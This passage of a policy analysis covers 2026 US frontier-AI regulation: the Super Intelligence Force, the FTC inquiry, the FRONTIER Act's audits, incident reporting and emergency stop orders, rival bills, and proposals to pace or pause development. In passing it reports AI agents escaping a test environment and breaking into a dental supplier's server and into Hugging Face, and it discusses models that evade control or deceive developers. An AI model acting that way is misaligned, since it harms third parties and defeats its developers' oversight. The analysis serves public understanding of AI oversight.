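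The Super Intelligence Force's report to Trump is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But officials discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

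Instead they divided up the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees, led by Michael on reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a separate group on putting the accord into practice. David Sacks, who had lobbied against Trump's first draft order on testing, will lead a study of the risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity, and what the Force calls "model control and accountability".

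Michael's committee could matter most for the dental supplier. Michael's job is to design a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But they didn't say how many hours count as a delay, which incidents qualify, or what would happen to a company that didn't report one. Without a legal duty to report, failing to do so would rarely be an offence by itself.

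The administration could try to create that duty without Congress, as Biden did when he used the Defense Production Act to demand reports. That would be awkward for Trump, who revoked Biden's order. A statute would be easier to defend in court and would last longer. It could also require the company to tell the victim as well as the government.

Kupor seems ready to go further than the accord. On October 12 he said the government was "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to corporate boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A right to inspect would be a change, because the signatories promised audits but did not promise to let the government see them. Officials would need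 the companies' consent or a law to get that right.

Democrats mainly objected to the Force's lack of authority. Trahan said it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia welcomed Clayton's appointment, but said nobody knew whether his role would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models. The charter partly answers Warner's question by including standards in the report, but as recommendations rather than enforceable rules.

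### The FTC and Congress start asking questions

The FTC, Ferguson's agency, may be the first to test existing law. On September 30, the day after the accord, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology poses to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer. It concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

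The FTC was preparing civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, to make executives hand over documents and testify. A senior FTC official said that the United States had to win the race for superintelligence and that the agency wasn't telling companies to stop. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of October 1, the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation.

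ChannelNews reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a research group that AI companies have brought in to investigate their safety incidents. METR may have some of the best evidence about those incidents. But companies share sensitive records with it voluntarily, and they may be less open with an investigator whose files the FTC can demand. The FTC could reduce that risk by seeking evidence from the companies first.

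In Congress, Democratic leaders of House committees have asked five frontier AI companies to report cases of misalignment and other safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Their request is much more precise than the Force's warning. If the developer in the example discovered the break-in at 8 a.m. on Monday, it would have until 8 a.m. on Wednesday to tell Congress. Because the deadline runs from detection, a company that didn't monitor its agents might never have anything to report, so a reporting rule needs to be paired with a monitoring rule.

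The Democrats made that request while they were in the minority, so the companies could refuse. From January they can issue subpoenas, and the National Law Review expects demands for documents and executive testimony early in 2027. A subpoena can be used to obtain the logs of a past incident and to make the engineers who ran the test testify under oath. It is poorly suited to future incidents, and a permanent 48-hour rule would require legislation.

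## Audits and emergency stop orders: the bills in Congress

During 2026 some members of Congress drafted a compromise between licensing every model and relying on existing law. A developer could release a model without asking the government first, but would have to publish a safety plan, let outsiders check its work and report serious incidents. The government could order the developer to stop if a model looked likely to cause a disaster.

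The clearest example is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party. One of those four, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

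### Which companies and which risks

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties grow with its size, which the bill measures over the previous three years and across affiliated companies. Each row of the table adds to the duties above it.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
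|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; send regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether the framework is good enough |

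A company has to exceed both figures to move up a level. A laboratory with rich investors and no product could therefore spend $20 billion on training and have to do little more than report incidents, even if its staff used the model all day.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would keep the rules from reaching small companies as computing gets cheaper, a problem that the Senate's earlier licensing bills didn't solve. But if better training methods let developers build dangerous models below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. The bill also lacks the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

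Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
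- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The attack on a single hospital in the earlier example would probably not meet the definition unless dozens of patients were seriously harmed. An attack using the same exploit on 200 hospitals at once could easily meet it.

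### Two kinds of check

A safety framework would have to explain how the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

Each year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer could not tie the auditor's pay to the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. This audit would have the same limit as those in the White House accord, because a company could pass by following a weak framework.

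For the largest developers, the bill therefore adds a check on the plan itself. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months.

Suppose an IVO delivers a critical report on March 1. Commerce receives it at the same time as the developer, so the company can't negotiate the wording first. The developer has until March 15 to explain what it has done or will do about each recommendation. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. By March 31 the developer must send Commerce a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

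The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the fixes. It requires Commerce to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create that duty. Unless they do, a developer could reply that it disagrees and accept the embarrassment.

IVOs also apply a permissive standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of each into account. A model with a one-in-100 chance of causing $20 billion in damage has an expected damage of $200 million. Its developer could easily claim larger benefits, and the more useful the model, the more danger the test would allow. A fixed limit on the probability of disaster would avoid this, but nobody can yet measure that probability well enough to enforce a limit.

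### Who checks the IVO?

The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. Credit-rating agencies worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks selling mortgage bonds could hire whichever agency gave the best rating.

The bill's main safeguard is that Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't made. This gives IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find.

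IVOs would be largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Nobody could sue an IVO for property damage, however large. People who were seriously hurt, or the families of those who died, could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The immunity would not cover developers.

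There is a reasonable case for limiting IVOs' liability. An IVO with 80 employees could not pay for a $10 billion disaster, and few insurers would cover it, so without a limit there might be no IVOs to hire. But the bill goes further than necessary. It could have capped damages at a multiple of the IVO's fees and still let victims sue for carelessness. As written, it relies almost entirely on Commerce to punish bad work, and Commerce may hesitate to close an IVO if only two or three exist. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they seem.

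In her review of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan suggests using government assessors as a simpler alternative. With only about five frontier laboratories to assess, she argues, they could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. They would also have less reason to please a client. But the existing federal testers are short of money and exposed to pressure from the White House. A president might find it harder to silence a private IVO that answers to both the developer and the Commerce Department.

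### Seventy-two hours to report

A frontier developer of any size would have to report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it had happened. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill lists four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk.

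The earlier example of a test agent that broke into a dental supplier's server shows a gap in this list. The agent took 3,000 records, but the damage was far less than $1 billion. The developer would have to report the break-in only if it counted as a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. The developer could argue that its engineers never lost control of the agent because they could switch it off at any time. Even if the developer did have to report the break-in, the report would go to Commerce in confidence, and the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the supplier.

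Breaking the reporting or auditing rules could cost up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The US attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, but a federal lawsuit would pause a state's case over the same violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted a similar rule in an earlier draft. An administration friendly to a company could use such a rule to replace an aggressive state lawsuit with a lenient federal one.

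### The emergency-order clock

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it poses a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. An order can be narrow, for example blocking only one group of users or applying only until the developer adds a particular safeguard.

Suppose an IVO concludes on February 26, 2027, that a released model could soon help criminals disable hospitals across a region. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also describes this duty. The secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. Normally he would first have to let the developer respond and fix the problem, but he can skip that step if he explains in writing why the danger requires immediate action.

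The order takes effect at once, and the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, March 11, the secretary has until April 10, 30 days later, to hold the hearing and decide. A provisional order ends seven days after that decision or 45 days after it began, whichever comes first. If the secretary decides on April 10, seven days later would be April 17, so the order ends at the 45-day limit, April 15, unless he has replaced it with a final one.

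If a developer requests a hearing on March 2, it gets a decision by April 1, and the provisional order against it ends by April 8. If it doesn't request one, the secretary can issue a final order once the ten days are over.

A final order issued on April 15 lasts 90 days, until July 14. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, so the first renewal could run until October 12. There is no limit on the number of renewals, but each needs a new written finding based on current facts. A developer's model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to justify keeping it off longer. During that time the developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

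Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, so a company could be out of business for six weeks on the government's decision alone. At the hearing, the secretary would have the burden of proof and would have to show the developer the evidence, but could also choose the hearing officer. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the challenge.

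Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Would this have changed what happened to Anthropic?

If section 8 had applied to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export controls, which lasted 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic would still have had no review by a judge during that time. But it would have received a written explanation and a list of conditions for getting the models back, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

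Lutnick would also have had to claim that a catastrophe was present or impending. The publicly known evidence, a few software vulnerabilities and one working exploit, looks far too thin for that. Anthropic argued in its defence that eight other models could write the same exploit, but the bill is unclear about whether this would count. It excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". Yet it also covers a model's help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", and Anthropic could argue that anyone could have got the same help from a rival's chatbot.

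Two provisions make the secretary's job too easy. He must prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order only if he has already published methods for making one, so he can skip the assessment by not publishing any. He must also consult the under secretary for AI security, a new official he would appoint, but he can ignore the advice.

To stop officials from using other laws instead, the bill would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause matters a great deal to developers after June, but a future secretary could get around it. Lutnick's stated reason was the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and say that he wasn't acting on catastrophic risk, and the company would have to persuade a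 court otherwise.

An emergency order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to others who had already downloaded a model's weights.

### How the state-law clause changed

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to act.

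The draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). It drew opposition from unions, consumer groups and the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI, who said it couldn't be "the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called restricting states "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

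After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the ban to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks to the public or officials, audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws such as those on fraud. The earlier ban was temporary, but the July version has no expiry date.

That ban also covers more than the federal duties meant to replace state law. Suppose a company trains a biology model with 10^24 operations and a thief copies its weights. The federal rule wouldn't require the company to report the theft, because the model is below the threshold. Read literally, the bill would also stop a state from passing an AI law that did.

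The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favourable.

### The rival bills

By November, when Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan was rewriting the bill without Obernolte's agreement. Lau and colleagues report that her revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

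Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a full draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the bill's rules "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the bill left room for safeguards in her state of Utah. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. The liability rule would help the dental supplier much as Trahan's separate liability bill would.

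In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge SAFE the strongest of three serious frontier bills. The third is the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on IVOs, but it is a licensing bill because it would require approval before each release.

Anthropic wrote a bill too. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the government halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

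| Proposal | Main duties | What it covers | Who could act | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety frameworks, licensed audits every six months, incident reports | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Commerce sets standards; federal and state attorneys general sue | Bars rules on model development for three years |
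| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks, audits, IVO reviews, incident reports | Models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger developers | Commerce secretary issues stop orders; federal and state attorneys general sue | Bars rules on three subjects, with no expiry |
| Anthropic's draft, autumn | Testing, safety plans, outside evaluators, incident reports | The largest developers | A judge, if Commerce asks | Overrides some laws on the same subjects |
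| Trahan's revision, November | FRONTIER's duties, plus audits of AI systems that build AI | Frontier models | A Commerce regulator | Overrides only weaker laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government safety standards and tests | Frontier models, before internal use or release | Commerce secretary | Leaves stronger laws alone |
| MONITOR Act, December | Approval before release | Advanced models | A Commerce regulator | Leaves stronger laws alone |

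Senate negotiators from both parties had expected to introduce a bill in mid-September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft included a duty of care for AI companies, government power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. The bill was not among the three that Hashim and colleagues considered serious contenders in December.

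### Too much power or too little?

Companies have good reason to worry about who would hold the stop power, which both the FRONTIER Act and SAFE would give to the commerce secretary. In late 2026 the secretary was still Lutnick, and House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced his decisions. A biased secretary could use a 45-day order to hurt one company just as its rival launched a product, and no court could examine the secretary's evidence until the damage was done.

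Anthropic would require officials to go to a judge before issuing a stop order. This needn't be slow, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side. But much of the evidence may be classified or highly technical, and a judge who has never seen a cyber evaluation might refuse a necessary order. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary act alone for five days and requiring a judge's approval after that. This would allow a quick response to a real emergency while limiting the harm a dishonest order could do.

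Other critics say the bills wait too long to intervene. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* attacked Anthropic's version for this, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. The criticism is partly a misunderstanding, since officials could act on a forecast before anyone died. But the emergency power wouldn't cover a model that was likely to kill 30 people, and it is hard to think of another product that the government would have to leave on sale in those circumstances.

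The number makes more sense as a limit on abuse of the stop order. Without it, the secretary could stop any model that might hurt somebody, which covers nearly all of them. A better remedy for smaller dangers would be an ordinary power to order repairs, with longer deadlines and full court review. The July bill lets the attorney general ask a court to enforce its reporting and auditing rules, but it gives nobody a general power to make a developer fix an unsafe model.

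Critics also object that a developer would need no approval before release. If the company in the hospital example published its model's weights on December 15, an IVO report the following spring would come too late. The original FRONTIER Act does little about this beyond requiring developers to run and publish assessments by the day of release. SAFE does better because testing would come before release, but that brings back the delays and disputes over standards that come with licensing. OpenAI's blueprint takes a middle course that satisfies neither side. Khan explains that federal testers would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline.

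The cost looks modest for companies of this size, though supporters of light regulation can object to it. Much of the June draft followed laws that developers already faced in California, New York and Illinois. Scott Franklin, the Florida Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said that tying its duties to spending would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". The act's tiers mostly support his claim, because a company that spends $1 billion on AI can afford an annual audit.

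Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, defended the July bill on different grounds. He admitted it was "not perfect" but called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could pass. That argument was strong in a Republican Congress, but its force after November depends on how many Republican votes the stronger bills would lose.

### What could become law

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats can then pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they will need at least four Republicans in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

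Overriding state laws is no longer the obvious way to get those votes, because it can also lose Republican votes, as the 2025 moratorium did. Obernolte wanted an override from Trahan, but none of the three leading bills would now override stronger state laws, and Maloy has put her name to a bill that leaves states free to go further. An override might still help with the president, since a national standard is his main request to Congress.

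There are other signs of Republican interest. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members from both parties by December. He has also argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards. In a survey that Hendrix cites, 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. These signs are encouraging for the bills' supporters, but support from three or four House members doesn't give them the four senators they need.

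Trump remains the larger obstacle. He has dismissed the idea that AI will take over the world as a "hoax" and said the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. He might accept a law that wrote the accord's audits and an incident-reporting rule into statute, since the companies have already promised the audits and his task force is studying incident reporting. He has less reason to accept section 8's limit on his freedom to use other laws against a model, the part developers would value most.

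Members could attach an AI measure to the annual defence bill, which is much harder to veto. They were already trying to add limits on chip exports to the 2027 bill. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him, but most members wanted that bill for reasons unrelated to the provisions he disliked. An AI measure would also need to be part of a bill that most members wanted for other reasons, and leaders of both parties would have to agree to include it.

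Delay is a problem even if a bill passes. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after Commerce licensed the first suitable one, so the requirement could easily start 18 months after enactment. Most of SAFE's duties would also start after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this wait the bill's biggest problem. If Trump signed SAFE on July 1, 2027, those duties would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before he leaves office. Until then, the government would have little besides the emergency orders.

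## Pacing requirements, pauses and bans

Most safety bills in Congress in late 2026 would let developers train more powerful models as fast as they liked. Some members of Congress and many of the people who build the models wanted the government to control the speed of development as well.

Supporters' best argument for a mandatory slowdown is about competition. Suppose two companies are 13 weeks apart, and the leader wants to spend six weeks improving its security before it trains its next model. It would lose nearly half its lead by waiting alone, but none of it if a law made both companies wait. Each company may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. A private agreement to slow down could also break antitrust law.

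Supporters also worry that AI now helps build AI. The research group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the change, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, an auditor who visits once a year has to catch up on what used to be two years of progress. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about the whole industry. But officials can lift a restriction that slows development too much, whereas they can't recall a dangerous model once copies have spread.

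### Four different proposals

"Slowing down AI" can refer to at least four proposals, which would have very different effects on a company that plans to train a model.

- **Building the means to slow down later.** Officials develop tools such as ways to check what a data centre is computing. The company trains its model as planned.
- **Disclosure and audit of AI research done by AI.** The company trains as planned, but it has to record how much of the work its models do and show the records to an outsider.
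- **A temporary pause.** The company can't start until the pause ends.
- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** The company can start in March unless the planned model would be superintelligent, in which case it can never start.

Disclosure has the most support among lawmakers drafting frontier safety bills. Representative Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would require it, and Senator Cantwell's framework would make developers report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", according to Crowell & Moring. Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build more capable successors, which then build their own. Officials would struggle to know when to intervene without disclosure, although disclosure alone doesn't slow development.

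### What people in the industry asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Willison. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", Fortune (2026) reported.

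The signers wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and did not ask for a pause. People at rival companies probably found it easier to agree on such a modest request. It is also a sensible place to start, because a pacing limit that nobody can check would mainly slow down honest companies.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He cited the growing use of AI to build AI and a July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

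His essay asked governments to require every frontier company to match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. It also asked them to help companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult, and to try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

In 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Amodei thought early calls for a pause like this one made little sense. He argued that the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the danger.

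On November 30 he proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop future ones, and letting a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

Suppose a company uses each new model to help build the next, which takes 30 days. With no waiting period, it could produce about 12 models a year. A 14-day wait would cut that to about eight, and a 90-day wait to three. If each model took 180 days to build, the 90-day wait would reduce output by only a third. The wait would therefore have a small effect while development is slow and a large one if AI made it very fast. These figures assume work on the next model stops during the wait. In practice the company could continue with its older models, so the real effect would be smaller.

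Amodei also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote the same day that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing "successive capability thresholds". If a government agency judged those safeguards, the requirement would be close to the licence that Altman requested in 2023 and opposed in 2025.

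In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version the next day. The bill would ban superintelligence and impose a pause covering systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that wasn't already released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

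After the pause, a licensing regime would require companies to get a federal charter to build advanced AI and approval for each public release, and would give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. An earlier public statement backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio instead called for a prohibition that could end once there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes that statement in a draft of a different bill.

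The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* could cover current models. It includes a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured computers without permission. Current models arguably do both, since Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Casar said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," but a court could find that the ban covers it if meeting one of those criteria is enough.

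On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reported this as a call for Trump to act, although the passages it quotes ask Congress to act. A senator's declaration has no legal effect, but a president can declare an emergency and use powers that Congress has reserved for emergencies, such as the economic powers behind Biden's proposed cloud-computing rules. The economic powers mostly concern foreign transactions and would be a weak basis for stopping an American company from training a model in Texas. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

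He had tried a less direct approach in March, with a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate (2026)). The halt would slow development by limiting the supply of computing power, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

Several other Democrats want to restrict self-improving AI. Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress puts safeguards in place. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, would ban both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence altogether.

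### How Trump and the Republicans answered

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On September 22 he told the United Nations that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, which also ruled out much of what the employees had requested.

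The bankruptcy argument is weak against Amodei's plan because a company that must slow down along with its competitors can keep its customers and its lead, and may save money on training. Trump would have had better grounds to suspect the leading companies of trying to protect their position.

After Trump chose him to lead the AI task force, Jay Clayton also said that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. On this view, if the United States steps back, others will build the technology and decide how to use it. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country. It is a weaker objection to a 90-day wait, which might give up only part of the country's lead, and it hardly applies to disclosure.

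House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a more cautious answer, saying that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley has come closest to supporting a slowdown. In November, after heavy Republican losses in the midterms, he urged his colleagues to act before they lost their majority and called for a moratorium on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But he has said he doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity's survival. In September he preferred making AI companies liable for the harm their agents cause and rejected any antitrust exemption that would let them work together, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

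The Associated Press reported in December that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down, but it didn't name them. Local opposition to data centres often concerns electricity bills, noise and pollution. A moratorium that Republicans supported for those reasons might end when companies agreed to pay for their own power, even if their models were no safer.

### A cap that gets weaker every year

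An enforceable rule needs a trigger that officials can measure. They can measure the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. But like any compute threshold, it doesn't measure a model's abilities.

Suppose Congress caps training at 10^25 operations in 2027. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the limit. Now assume that better training methods each year halve the computation needed for the same ability.

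| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | Allowed under a fixed cap? | Cap needed to hold ability at its 2027 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 × 10^25 | No | 10^25 |
| 2028 | 3 × 10^25 | No | 5 × 10^24 |
| 2029 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2030 | 7.5 × 10^24 | Yes | 1.25 × 10^24 |

By 2030 the company could legally build a model as capable as the one Congress had stopped. If the required computation halved every six months instead, it could do so by mid-2028. It might get there even sooner by distilling a larger model already on the market.

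The bill partly addresses this problem by having the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year. But the secretary would need to know how quickly training methods were improving, and companies treat those methods as trade secrets. A falling threshold would also cover more and more developers, and at the 2030 cap in the table, the government would be policing many ordinary computing jobs. A computing cluster just large enough for Biden's reporting rule, running at 40 percent of its top speed, would take about three days to perform 10^25 operations but less than nine hours to reach the 2030 cap.

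### Inspection, penalties and an end date

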